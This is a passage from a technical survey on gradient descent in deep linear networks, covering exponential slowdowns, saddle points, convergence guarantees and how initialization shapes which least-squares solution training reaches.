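The first is Xavier initialization, which draws every entry of a d × d matrix at random with mean zero and variance 1/d. For a chain, d = 1, so each weight has variance 1. The product also has variance 1, but rare large products account for nearly all of it. A Gaussian weight of variance 1 has a mean absolute value just under 0.8, so the product of N weights has a mean absolute value below 0.8^N, which is about 0.000014 for 50 layers. The couplings are similarly small.

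Shamir proved that, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially with N, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in N to bring the loss within a fixed distance of its minimum. This holds even for large steps, up to a bound that grows exponentially with N. Most of the proof shows that the gradient stays tiny throughout a region around the starting point that gradient descent takes exponentially many steps to leave. A tiny gradient at the starting point alone would not be enough, because the gradient could grow quickly nearby.

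The second kind of start sets every weight close to 1, following a practice inspired by residual networks, whose layers begin close to the identity. The product and the gradients are then of ordinary size. If the target is negative, for instance −1, this is a wrong-sign start with nearly tied weights. All the weights fall together, and once they are below about 3/4, their product is exponentially small in N, although no weight is near zero. Progress almost stops until one weight crosses zero. The others then grow again, and p moves quickly to −1. Shamir plots a run with seven weights that goes through these stages, and proves that the slow stage takes exponentially many steps.

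The equal-weight equation implies that, with target −1, nearly equal weights take roughly 2^(N−2)/(N − 2) time units to fall from 1 to ½. That is 32 units for 10 layers and 9.6 million for 30. Nearly equal weights delay a two-layer model by only a few time units, but the delay is prohibitively long with 30 layers because each weight's gradient is scaled by the product of 29 other shrinking weights instead of by one.

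A third theorem shows that, for squared error and under mild conditions, gradient descent reaches the target to any accuracy in a number of steps at most exponential in N, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of the conditions keeps the weights from being too nearly tied. So the limit p = s is correct for these chains, but nobody could observe it in a deep one. In the example with 30 layers, p is about 0.00000001 after a million time units. Anyone who stopped there would conclude that training ends at the zero map, and no practical amount of further training would correct the mistake. A theorem about where training ends helps predict a real run only if the run can get there in a feasible amount of time.

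Shamir contrasts these results with the finding of Arora, Cohen and Hazan that adding layers can speed up training. The equal-weight equation is consistent with both. For the same p, a chain of N layers moves faster than a single layer when Np^(2−2/N) > 1, which means p > 0.5 for two layers and p > 0.4 for four. Depth slows the beginning of training and speeds up the end, so the net effect depends on how much of the path lies near zero. The gain at the end is smaller in practice than in gradient flow, because a faster rate near the solution requires a smaller step size.

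Shamir's theorems apply directly to networks with wider layers only in special cases. For example, if the target and all the starting matrices are diagonal, the matrices stay diagonal and the network splits into separate chains. To test other cases, Shamir trained networks of two to eight layers, each a 25 × 25 matrix, towards the negative of the identity matrix. Each of the 50 runs per setting stopped when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps. The number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth under Xavier initialization, and also when the matrices started very close to the identity, with random entries of variance 1/(25N)² added. With a larger variance of 1/(25N), the exponential growth disappeared.

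Shamir suggests a geometric explanation. A single number must pass through zero to change sign, and the gradients of a deep chain are tiny there, but a matrix can go around any particular point on its way to the target. Experiments with other objectives suggested that exponential slowdowns are not especially common in wider networks, although gradient descent does not always avoid the flat regions.

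## Does a full network reach the least-squares solution without weight decay?

Without weight decay, a chain of single numbers reaches its target from almost every start, but training has more places to stop when the layers are matrices. Here λ = 0 and the training inputs span the input space, so there is exactly one least-squares solution, W* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. Let q be its rank and r the width of the narrowest layer, counting input and output. If r is smaller than q, the product of the layers cannot equal W*, and the weights are at a global minimum when their product is the best-fitting map of rank r.

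### Where the gradient vanishes

At a critical point of a chain, the product is either s or 0, but a matrix network can also have critical points where it has learned only part of the least-squares solution. Let σ_1 ≥ … ≥ σ_q > 0 be the singular values of W*X, the best map's predictions on the training inputs, and let u_1, …, u_q be the corresponding perpendicular output directions. At every critical point of a network with two or more layers, the end-to-end map is W* followed by a projection onto some subset of these directions, so the network has learned each direction either perfectly or not at all. The loss exceeds the least-squares loss by half the sum of σ_j² over the directions it has not learned.

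The proof is short. Let S be the symmetric square root of XXᵀ, and write M = WS and Q = W*S. The loss is then ½‖M − Q‖² plus a constant, and Q has the same σ_j and u_j as W*X. Setting the gradients of the last and first layers to zero, and multiplying them by W_Nᵀ and W_1ᵀ, gives

(Q − M)Mᵀ = 0 and Mᵀ(Q − M) = 0.

So M and the remainder Q − M act on perpendicular input directions and produce perpendicular outputs. Q's singular directions are split between them, and M has the same singular value as Q along each direction it contains. Bah and colleagues also prove the converse, that every subset of at most r of Q's singular directions corresponds to a critical point.

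For example, suppose XXᵀ = I, W* = diag(2, 1), and the hidden layers are at least two units wide. Then the end-to-end map at a critical point has four possible values.

| End-to-end map | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) | 0 |
| diag(2, 0) | 0.5 |
| diag(0, 1) | 2 |
| 0 | 2.5 |

Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a deep linear network's loss is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the only remaining risk is that it converges to a saddle.

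The saddle with map diag(0, 1) has learned the weaker direction and missed the stronger one. Rotating the learned direction towards the missing one by an amount t lowers the excess loss from 2 to 2 − t². The rank stays at 1 during the rotation, so small changes to the first and last layers are enough to start it at any depth. At diag(2, 0), no such rotation helps because the map is already the best one of rank 1. The network can only improve by adding another direction, which has to pass through every layer.

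### Strict and degenerate saddles

A saddle is strict if the loss curves downwards in some direction, meaning that the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue. Otherwise the saddle is degenerate, and the loss falls only through terms of third or higher order.

The origin, where all weights are zero, shows how this depends on depth. Move away from it along a ray, so that layer i equals tV_i for fixed matrices V_i, and let Z = V_N…V_1. The loss along the ray is

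½‖Y‖² − t^N tr(ZXYᵀ) + ½t^(2N)‖ZX‖².

Unless YXᵀ = 0, we can choose the V_i so that the trace is positive, and the loss falls as t grows from zero. Reversing the sign of one V_i makes the loss rise, so the origin is a saddle. For N = 2 the loss falls at order t², and the saddle is strict. For N ≥ 3 all second derivatives are zero at the origin, as in a chain, and the saddle is degenerate.

The same happens at saddles where the network has already learned some directions. If a two-layer network has W_1 = W_2 = diag(√2, 0), adding t to the second diagonal entry of each layer gives the map diag(2, t²), and the loss falls by about t². With three layers, each equal to diag(2^(1/3), 0), the same change gives a second entry of t³, which is too small to affect the second derivatives of the loss.

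Deep networks can still have strict saddles. The three layers diag(1, 0), diag(1, 5) and diag(2, 0) also have the product diag(2, 0), but the middle layer has a nonzero entry in the missing direction. Adding t to the second entries of the outer two layers makes the product's second entry 5t², so this saddle is strict. Wendin and Altafini show that a saddle where the network has learned the k strongest directions is degenerate if at least three layers have rank exactly k and none has a lower rank. In a chain, this means a saddle is strict if exactly two weights are zero and degenerate if three or more are.

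### Why training settles at one critical point

The proof that gradient flow converges to a critical point from every start has three steps.

The end-to-end map W stays bounded because the loss never rises. WX therefore never gets much farther from Y than it was at the start, and because the inputs span the input space, bounding WX also bounds W.

The separate layers must stay bounded too, which doesn't follow from a bound on their product. Here Bah and colleagues use the conserved imbalance between adjacent layers. In the expression WWᵀ = W_N…W_1W_1ᵀ…W_Nᵀ, they replace W_1W_1ᵀ by W_2ᵀW_2 plus a constant matrix, then do the same for the next pair, until they reach (W_NW_Nᵀ)^N plus terms of lower degree. If W_N grew without limit, the highest-degree term would dominate and WWᵀ would grow as well. Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear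 Neural Networks*, made the bound explicit. With ‖·‖₂ for the largest singular value, and δ for the largest value of ‖W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ‖₂ over adjacent layers, every layer satisfies

‖W_i‖₂² ≤ ‖W‖₂^(2/N) + (N + 1)²δ.

Boundedness is still not enough. For some smooth functions, a bounded gradient flow circles forever, approaching a whole ring of critical points without settling at any of them. The squared-error loss is a polynomial in the weights, and the Łojasiewicz inequality rules this out for polynomials. Near any critical point with loss L_c, there are constants C > 0 and θ between ½ and 1 (with θ < 1) such that

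|L − L_c|^θ ≤ C‖∇L‖.

The gradient therefore cannot be tiny unless the loss is already very close to L_c. Along the flow, L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so (L − L_c)^(1−θ) falls at a rate of at least (1 − θ)‖∇L‖/C. Since ‖∇L‖ is also the speed of the weights, the distance they still have to travel is at most

C(L − L_c)^(1−θ)/(1 − θ).

A path of finite length converges to a single point, but that point could be a saddle. In a network with N ≥ 2 layers, along a ray from the origin where the trace is positive, the loss changes like t^N and the gradient like t^(N−1), where t is the distance from the origin. The Łojasiewicz exponent θ must therefore be at least 1 − 1/N there. If θ is above ½, convergence can be slower than exponential.

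### Almost every start with two layers

Near a strict saddle, gradient flow exponentially magnifies any displacement along a downward-curving direction, so only precisely chosen starting points can converge to the saddle. Mathematicians had already proved that such points have measure zero for discrete steps, and Bah and colleagues extended the result to gradient flow by sampling the flow at regular time intervals.

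For N = 2, they also proved that every saddle is strict. If the network has learned fewer directions than it could, at least one direction in its hidden layer is unused, because either the first layer's output has no component along it or the second layer maps it to zero. Small changes to both layers can use it to fit a missing direction, which lowers the loss at second order. These results give their main theorem for two layers, that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. If the hidden layer has at least q units, the end-to-end map at that minimum is W*.

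For N ≥ 3, their 2020 theorem guarantees only that, from almost every start, the end-to-end map converges to the best fit among matrices of some rank k. This rank depends on the start and lies between 0 and the smaller of q and r. In the example with W* = diag(2, 1), the theorem rules out diag(0, 1) as a limit, but not diag(2, 1), diag(2, 0) or 0.

The proof fails because the avoidance theorem shows only that almost no start converges to a strict saddle. With three or more layers, the best maps of rank k can belong to degenerate saddles, which the theorem does not cover. This gap matters because degenerate saddles of other functions can attract many starts. For example, f(x) = x³ has a critical point at zero that is not a minimum, since f is lower to its left. Gradient flow obeys dx/dt = −3x², so every positive start converges to zero.

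Deep linear networks may not behave like this. In a chain of any depth, only starts with tied weights can reach a saddle, even a degenerate one. In larger networks, the conservation laws allow only balanced starts to converge to the origin, because all the imbalances are zero there, and balanced starts have measure zero. The laws do not rule out convergence to every degenerate saddle with nonzero layers, because such saddles can have nonzero imbalances.

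Bah and colleagues conjecture that the two-layer result holds for every depth. They trained autoencoders, networks whose targets are their own inputs, with 2, 5 and 10 layers from random Gaussian weights, and all converged to the best map of the allowed rank. They also constructed a two-layer example with one hidden unit that fails to reach the best map. The first layer starts along the strongest input direction and the second starts as its exact negative, like the start (1, −1) in a chain, and both layers shrink to zero. In their simulations of such starts, the end-to-end map approached zero, then moved away from it, probably because of rounding errors, and slowly approached the best fit.

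### Gradient descent with finite steps

Finite steps do not conserve the imbalance exactly, because in a step of size η the terms of order η cancel but terms of order η²‖∇L‖² remain. A small enough step also lowers the loss by roughly η‖∇L‖², so the total drift in the imbalance over the whole run is at most about η times the initial loss. Nguegnang and colleagues used this idea to prove that the layers stay bounded and gradient descent converges to a critical point if the steps are small enough and their sum is infinite. For nearly balanced starts, with a fixed bound on the size of the end-to-end map, their limit on the step size shrinks roughly as 1/N³ for deep networks, not exponentially.

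They then proved, as for gradient flow, that almost every start reaches a global minimum for N = 2 and a best fit of some rank k for N ≥ 3. Because the safe step size depends on the start, the theorem covers starts in a bounded set and requires steps small enough for the whole set. The step size must stay constant or go to zero no faster than a multiple of 1/t at step t, and it cannot adapt to the weights during training. For N ≥ 3, the theorem again leaves open whether the rank is as large as possible, and in 2021 they restated the conjecture that it always is.

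### Starting close enough to the solution

For some starts we can prove that a deep network reaches W* without classifying any saddles. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, do this for whitened data, which in the scaling used here means XXᵀ = I. The excess loss is then ½‖W − W*‖². They require three things:

- No hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output.
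- The initial layers are nearly balanced.
- The initial map satisfies ‖W(0) − W*‖ ≤ σ_min − c for some c > 0, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of W*. They call c the deficiency margin.

Any matrix without full rank is at least σ_min away from W*, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of W*. If the end-to-end map starts within σ_min − c of W*, it stays within that distance because the loss doesn't rise, so its singular values never fall below c. In balanced layers, this keeps the coupling away from zero. Under gradient flow, the excess loss then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2c^(2−2/N)t), so training doesn't stop at a saddle.

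The constants in the guarantee for finite steps are very conservative. With three layers, ‖W*‖ = 1 and c = 0.1, the largest permitted step size is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the theorem guarantees a 100-fold reduction in loss only after about 35 billion steps. In the paper's experiment with three layers and 128 input features from gas sensors, training took a few hundred steps or fewer when the random initial weights had a suitable size. Much smaller or larger weights slowed training by orders of magnitude, and the suitable range was narrower with eight layers. Training from balanced initial weights, made by drawing a random end-to-end map and splitting it evenly between the layers, converged quickly at almost every size tried.

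The condition on the margin is hard to meet with several outputs. For W* = diag(2, 1), training must start within a distance of 1 from W*, but the zero map is 2.24 away, so small random weights never qualify. With a single output, W* is one row and σ_min is its length, so the initial row only has to be closer to W* than zero is. A tiny random row satisfies this if it makes an acute angle with W*, which happens about half the time. Arora and colleagues prove that, for any chosen probability below 0.5, small balanced random starts reach the solution with at least that probability if there are enough input dimensions. When each layer is drawn independently, they show that the margin is positive with probability at least 0.49 for suitable sizes, but they leave open how often the layers are also nearly balanced.

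They also show that training can fail without these conditions on the start. Without the balance condition, gradient descent with any fixed step size fails from some starts that have a positive margin. Without the margin condition, some balanced starts fail at every step size, such as the tied start (1, −1) in a chain with target 1. But a missing margin doesn't usually lead to failure, and the figure of one half comes from the method of proof.

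### Networks with a one-neuron layer

For one family of deep networks, we know the limit from every balanced start. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer*, study whitened data and networks with a single neuron in at least one layer, which include every network with a single output. The end-to-end map has rank at most 1, so we can write it as s·uvᵀ, where s is its size and the unit vectors u and v are its output and input directions. If W* has distinct nonzero singular values σ_1 > σ_2 > …, with output directions u_i and input directions v_i, the best reachable map is σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ.

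The limit depends on the sums g_i = u_iᵀu + v_iᵀv. They obey

dg_i/dt = s^(1−2/N)(σ_i − uᵀW*v)g_i,

so a sum that starts at zero stays at zero, and the others keep their signs. The sum w_1 + w_2 in a two-layer chain behaves in the same way. Chen and colleagues prove that training from a nonzero map ends at σ_iu_iv_iᵀ for the first i with g_i(0) ≠ 0, and at the zero map if all the sums are zero. The table applies this to W* = diag(2, 1). The initial size s can be any positive number.

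| Initial u | Initial v | g_1, g_2 | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2, 0 | diag(2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1, 1 | diag(2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0, 2 | diag(0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 |

For random u and v, g_1 is almost never exactly zero, unless the input and output are both single numbers. So almost every balanced start reaches the best rank-1 map, at any depth. With a single output and at least two inputs, gradient flow from a nonzero balanced start fails only if the initial row points exactly opposite to W*, so a balanced random start succeeds with probability 1, not one half.

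Gradient descent can take a long time in deep networks if it starts close to a point from which it fails to reach the least-squares solution. If u and v begin almost exactly opposed to u_1 and v_1, with g_1 equal to a small number ε, the map first shrinks towards zero and then has to turn round. The equations for s, u and v imply that the delay grows like ln(1/ε) for two layers and like ε^(−(N−2)/2) for N ≥ 3. With four layers, the delay becomes about a hundred times longer when ε is a hundred times smaller. Chen and colleagues likewise find that convergence for N ≥ 3 can begin at a polynomial rate and become exponential only in the final stage.

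### Convergence rates from imbalance

A large imbalance can protect training from saddles just as a good starting position can. Suppose the data are whitened, all layers are square matrices of the same size, and each layer starts sufficiently larger than the one before it, in the sense that every eigenvalue of W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ is at least some c > 0. These matrices are conserved, so W_2ᵀW_2 can never have an eigenvalue below c, W_3ᵀW_3 can never have one below 2c, and so on up to (N − 1)c for the last layer. The coupling of the first layer therefore cannot vanish, and the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as

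e^(−2(N−1)!c^(N−1)t).

For example, three layers that start at 0, I and √2·I have c = 1. Their excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4t), whatever W* is. Nearby initial values also satisfy the condition, so a set of initial values with positive measure leads to the least-squares solution even for N ≥ 3.

Wendin and Altafini survey more general versions of this result, in which the layer widths can differ and the protected layer can be anywhere in the network, provided the imbalances on either side have suitable signs. Their basic estimate gives no positive rate if a hidden layer is narrower than both its neighbours. With two layers, almost every random start meets the condition if the hidden layer has at least as many units as the input and output together, because the imbalance then has enough eigenvalues of the right sign. With three or more layers of similar width and similar initial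 size, the guarantee usually doesn't apply, because the imbalances have eigenvalues of mixed sign.

### What was still unproved for three or more layers

In the work described here, nobody had proved that almost all ordinary random starts reach a global minimum in networks with N ≥ 3 and several units in every layer. Nor had anyone found a set of such starts with positive measure that converges to a degenerate saddle. In January 2022, Chen and colleagues called the extension to general networks "a challenging open problem". In November 2025, Wendin and Altafini still distinguished between strict saddles, which gradient methods almost surely avoid, and degenerate ones, which they wrote that gradient methods may in principle fail to avoid.

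## Which least-squares solution is reached when the data allow many?

The convergence results of the previous section assume that the data allow only one least-squares solution. When there are many, they differ only in unseen directions, where gradient descent leaves a single layer's initial response unchanged. Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, use this fact to choose in advance which solution gradient descent reaches. This is harder with a deep linear model, because its upper layers rescale the first layer's response to unseen directions.

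Here λ = 0 and the network has one output, so the end-to-end map is a single row w. (Several outputs raise the further question of the map's rank.)

### What the first layer keeps

Let z be an unseen direction, so that Xᵀz = 0. Multiplying the equation for the first layer by z gives

d(W_1z)/dt = −(W_N…W_2)ᵀ(WX − Y)Xᵀz = 0.

Training never changes W_1z, the first layer's response to z, whatever the network's depth. The whole network's response is W_N…W_2W_1z. The upper layers change during training to fit the data, and as they grow, they amplify W_1z.

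Suppose gradient descent trains a network with one hidden unit, f = v(a·x_1 + b·x_2), on one example with input (1, 0) and target 2. The weights start at a = v = 0.1 and b = 3, so the end-to-end map (va, vb) starts at (0.01, 0.3). The weights a and v behave like a two-layer chain with target 2, so both end at √2, while b stays at 3. The map ends at (2, 4.24), whereas a single layer with the same initial map would end at (2, 0.3). On the new input (0, 1), the two models predict 4.24 and 0.3, and the training data give no evidence about which prediction is better.

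The initial map can even be zero, as it is when a = 1, b = 3 and v = 0. Then v must grow to fit the example. Since a² − v² stays at 1, v ends at 1.25 and the map ends at (2, 3.75). By contrast, a single layer that starts at the zero map always reaches the minimum-norm solution, which here is (2, 0).

### Starting near zero

Now shrink all three initial weights of the first example by a common factor.

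| Initial (a, b, v) | Final map, two layers | Final map, one layer with the same initial map |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 3, 0.1) | (2, 4.24) | (2, 0.3) |
| (0.01, 0.3, 0.01) | (2, 0.424) | (2, 0.003) |
| (0.001, 0.03, 0.001) | (2, 0.042) | (2, 0.00003) |

The upper layer always ends at √2 because fitting the data requires it, so the unseen part of the final map is proportional to the initial b. Each tenfold reduction in the initial values adds only about 1.15 time units near the saddle at zero.

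The same reasoning works for any depth. Let every initial weight be α times a fixed number. The conserved imbalances between layers are then of order α², so the upper layers cannot end up much larger than fitting the data requires. The first layer's response to input directions absent from the data stays of order α, so the part of the map that acts on those directions vanishes as α goes to zero. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) proves this limit for fully connected networks of every depth. The theorem requires linearly independent examples, hidden layers as wide as the input, and fixed starting directions from which the training error goes to zero. The limits must be taken in order, first training time to infinity and then α to zero.

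Yun and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees the error reaches zero for any α > 0. The condition is that every matrix W_iW_iᵀ − W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} starts with no negative eigenvalues and the last one starts with only positive eigenvalues. It holds when the hidden layers start at α times the identity and the output layer starts at zero. The conserved imbalance then keeps training away from saddles, as in the previous section.

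Depth affects how small the start has to be. In a balanced network with one output, every layer has rank one and its only nonzero singular value is ‖w‖^(1/N). The length of the first layer's response to z is then |wz|/‖w‖^(1−1/N). This stays fixed, so during training the unseen part of the map grows by the factor

(‖w(∞)‖/‖w(0)‖)^(1−1/N).

For N = 1 the factor is 1. For two layers, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, give the limit in closed form. If w* is the minimum-norm solution and u is the unseen part of w(0), training ends at w* + κu, with

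κ² = (‖u‖² + √(‖u‖⁴ + 4‖w(0)‖²‖w*‖²)) / (2‖w(0)‖²).

As the initial map shrinks, κ grows without limit, but κu still goes to zero. The table applies the growth factor to the same training example, with balanced layers and an initial map of (0.001, 0.001).

| Layers N | Final map |
|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.001) |
| 2 | (2, 0.038) |
| 3 | (2, 0.126) |
| 4 | (2, 0.232) |
| 10 | (2, 0.724) |

The initial map can be tiny even when the initial weights are not. For example, if the product of ten balanced layers has norm 0.0014, each layer has norm 0.52, and initial weights of that size are far from the limit in the theorem.

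### Reaching the minimum norm without a tiny start

A two-layer network can also reach the minimum-norm solution exactly from large weights. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) shows that two orthogonality conditions on the initial weights are enough, provided training converges to a least-squares solution. For every unseen direction z and every seen direction s, the hidden vector W_1z must be orthogonal to the output weights and to W_1s. The first condition makes the initial map zero on unseen directions. The second keeps it zero there during training, because the output weights change only by adding multiples of the hidden vectors of training inputs.

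In the start (1, 3, 0) above, the first condition holds but the second fails, because both inputs feed the same hidden unit. Suppose instead that there are two hidden units, with x_1 feeding only the first and x_2 feeding only the second. The weight from x_2 is 3, and the output weights are (0.1, 0). The second output weight has zero gradient throughout training, so it stays at 0 and the map ends at (2, 0), even though the weight from x_2 is still 3.

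Setting up such a start requires knowing the data, but wide networks with random initial weights come close to it. If each weight of a network with h hidden units starts at a random value with variance 1/h, each hidden vector has a length of about 1 at any width, but two independent ones have an inner product of only about 1/√h. Min and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for large enough h, the distance between the trained map and the minimum-norm solution is at most a constant divided by √h, where the constant depends on the data. Quadrupling the width halves this bound.

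### Large starts

When the initial weights are large, small changes to them can fit the data. Consider two hidden units with the same first-layer weights and opposite output weights,

f = v_1(a_1x_1 + b_1x_2) + v_2(a_2x_1 + b_2x_2),

where v_2 starts at −α and the other five weights start at α. The units cancel at first, so the initial map is zero for every α. The equations have an exact solution for the example with input (1, 0) and target 2.

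| α | Final map | Final a_1 divided by initial a_1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (2, 0.014) | 141 |
| 0.1 | (2, 0.141) | 14.1 |
| 1 | (2, 0.910) | 1.55 |
| 10 | (2, 1.000) | 1.005 |

With α = 10, the network learns the example with little change to its weights. The weights that act on the training input each move by about 0.05, and the others don't move. With N layers and an initial map of zero, the necessary changes are of order 1/α^(N−1).

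Over such short distances, the one-layer result applies approximately, as in the very wide networks described earlier. Researchers call this the kernel or lazy regime. Training ends at the exact fit closest to the initial map, where the measure of distance depends on the initial weights. In the example, x_1 and x_2 share the output weights, so fitting the input (1, 0) moves the map along (2, 1). Training from large initial weights therefore ends near (2, 1), not at the minimum-norm solution.

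The cancellation between units is essential. A single unit with all weights equal to 10 has the initial map (100, 100), and training has to reduce a and v to 1.41, far from their initial values. The map ends at (2, 14.1). Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, therefore use initial weights that make the output zero, following earlier work by Chizat and colleagues.

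The ratio between the layers' initial weights can have the same effect as their overall size. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) studies a single hidden unit whose output weight starts much larger than its first-layer weights. Nearly all the learning then happens in the first layer. Starting from v = 10, a = 0 and b = 0.03, the map goes from (0, 0.3) to (2, 0.3001), almost exactly the result for one layer.

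### The mirror-flow argument

These examples have explicit solutions, but most networks don't. For some of the networks that don't, we can still use a general argument to find what training minimizes among all exact fits. This quantity is a function of the map, and we can find it without solving for the training path.

Write w as a column, and let g be the gradient of the squared error with respect to w. It is always a combination of the training inputs. In a deep model, the couplings turn the motion of the map into

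dw/dt = −Kg,

where K is a symmetric matrix. Suppose that K is invertible and that the conservation laws let us write it in terms of w alone. Then K(w)⁻¹dw/dt = −g.

Now suppose that K(w)⁻¹ is the Hessian of some strictly convex function Q. By the chain rule, the left-hand side is the rate of change of ∇Q(w), the gradient of Q. Integrating over the whole run shows that

∇Q(w(∞)) − ∇Q(w(0))

is a combination of training inputs. This difference is also the gradient, at w(∞), of the function

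R(w) = Q(w) − ∇Q(w(0))·w.

Exact fits differ from one another only in unseen directions. The gradient of R at w(∞) has no component in those directions, and R is convex, so w(∞) minimizes R among the exact fits. The flow of w is called a mirror flow. The argument assumes, without proving, that training reaches an exact fit.

With one layer, K is the identity and Q(w) = ½‖w‖². R is then half the squared distance from the starting point, up to a constant, so gradient descent again reaches the least-squares solution closest to that point.

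### Diagonal networks prefer few nonzero weights

In a diagonal network, each layer only rescales the input coordinates, and the output is the sum of the rescaled coordinates. Each entry of the map is therefore a product of weights that no other entry uses. Woodworth and colleagues study a two-layer version with w_i = u_i² − v_i², in which all the u_i and v_i start at α. The subtraction allows negative entries and makes the initial map zero without putting the network at a saddle.

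Gradient flow conserves u_iv_i = α², and

dw_i/dt = −4(u_i² + v_i²)g_i = −4√(w_i² + 4α⁴) g_i.

The matrix K is diagonal, and each diagonal entry depends only on its own w_i, so we can find Q by integrating one coordinate at a time. Up to a constant factor, the result is

Q(w) = Σ α² q(w_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

When α is large, the ratios w_i/α² are small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so training minimizes the sum of squares of the entries w_i. When α is very small, the ratios are very large and q(z) is close to |z| ln|z|. The factor ln|w_i/α²| is then nearly the same for all entries of ordinary size, so training approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. This solution tends to have many zero entries.

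Suppose the only example has input (1, 2) and target 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.2, 0.4), and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 0.5).

| Initial weights α | Final map of the diagonal network |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) |

A fully connected network with tiny initial weights ends near (0.2, 0.4) instead. Its first layer mixes all the coordinates, so rotating the inputs doesn't affect it, whereas a sum of absolute values depends on the choice of axes. Yun and colleagues trained both kinds of two-layer network on this example, starting them at the same end-to-end maps. The networks followed different paths to different solutions, and the end points matched the theory.

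The preference for zeros helps when many of the true coefficients are zero. If only r of d inputs affect the target, and the inputs are random and independent, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values predicts well from on the order of r·ln d examples, while the minimum-norm solution needs on the order of d. In simulations, Azulay and colleagues found that this benefit also requires the two layers to have initial weights of similar size. In their version, the layers have separate weights, and the sum of the squared initial weights, rather than their product, determines which limit applies. With 100 examples and 1,000 inputs, five of which affected the target, the test error stayed high when the layers were strongly unequal, even when the products were very small.

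Reaching the small-start limit can be impractical with two layers. If the input in the example is changed to (1, 1.1), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 0.909), but other solutions have sums only slightly larger. With α = 0.001, training ends at (0.21, 0.72). Reducing the first entry to 0.01 requires α of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that exponentially small initial weights always suffice and that some problems need them. Smaller initial weights are also closer to the saddle at zero, so training takes longer to leave it.

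The closest-solution rule for one layer doesn't carry over to the weights of a deeper model. Woodworth and colleagues computed which solutions gradient flow would reach if it ended at the exact fit closest to the initial weights, with distance measured between weights instead of maps. This rule gives the same limits as gradient flow for very small and very large α, but different solutions in between, and it approaches the sum of absolute values at a much less extreme α than gradient flow does.

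### Deeper diagonal networks depend on the starting direction

Woodworth and colleagues found the same two limits with three or more layers when all weights start at the same value α. The small-α limit becomes easier to reach, since α only has to be polynomially small. Because all weights start equal, their result doesn't show that the solution also depends on the direction of the initial weights.

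In an early result, Yun and colleagues started one layer at zero and gave the other N − 1 weights of coordinate i a common value αη_i. As α goes to zero, training minimizes Σ|w_i|/|η_i|^(N−2). For N = 2 this sum does not depend on the starting direction, and for N ≥ 3 an entry with larger initial weights is penalized less. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to generic starting directions, assuming that exact fits exist and that certain ties do not occur. The limit minimizes a weighted sum of absolute values, whose weights depend on the starting direction and can differ between positive and negative values of the same entry.

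Their explanation compares the times that the entries take to become large. Early in training the errors are nearly constant, so each entry's factors grow at a speed proportional to the correlation between its input and the targets. With two layers this growth is exponential, and an entry needs a time of about ln(1/α) divided by its speed. Its exact starting direction adds only a constant to the logarithm, which becomes negligible as α shrinks. With three layers, the time is

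D/(α × speed).

If the starting weights are α times a, b and c, with c the smallest in absolute value and ab > 0, the distance D to a large positive entry is the integral of 1/√((x² + a² − c²)(x² + b² − c²)) from x = c to infinity. The whole waiting time is proportional to D, so making α smaller doesn't reduce D's influence. These distances are the coefficients in the sum that training minimizes.

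Suppose the network in the earlier example, with input (1, 2) and target 1, has three layers. The first entry's weights start at (3α, 3α, 0) and the second's at (α, α, 0). The distances are π/6 and π/2, so the first entry's penalty is a third of the second's. The second input has twice the correlation with the target, but this doesn't make up for the larger penalty, so the first entry grows first and fits the example alone. As α goes to zero, the map approaches (1, 0). A two-layer diagonal network would approach (0, 0.5) from starts with the same threefold difference.

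### When the mirror-flow argument fails

The argument needs K⁻¹ to be a Hessian, which is a strong condition. Third derivatives of a function do not depend on the order of differentiation, so a Hessian H must satisfy

∂H_ij/∂w_k = ∂H_ik/∂w_j

for all i, j and k. Diagonal networks pass because their entries don't interact. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, give a general sufficient condition, which they call a commuting parametrization. Roughly, changing the weights along the gradient of one entry of the map and then along that of another must give the same result in either order. They also prove that every mirror flow comes from some model of this kind. Their necessary condition is slightly weaker than the sufficient one.

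Fully connected networks fail the test, because their entries share the upper layers. For two balanced layers,

K = ‖w‖I + wwᵀ/‖w‖,

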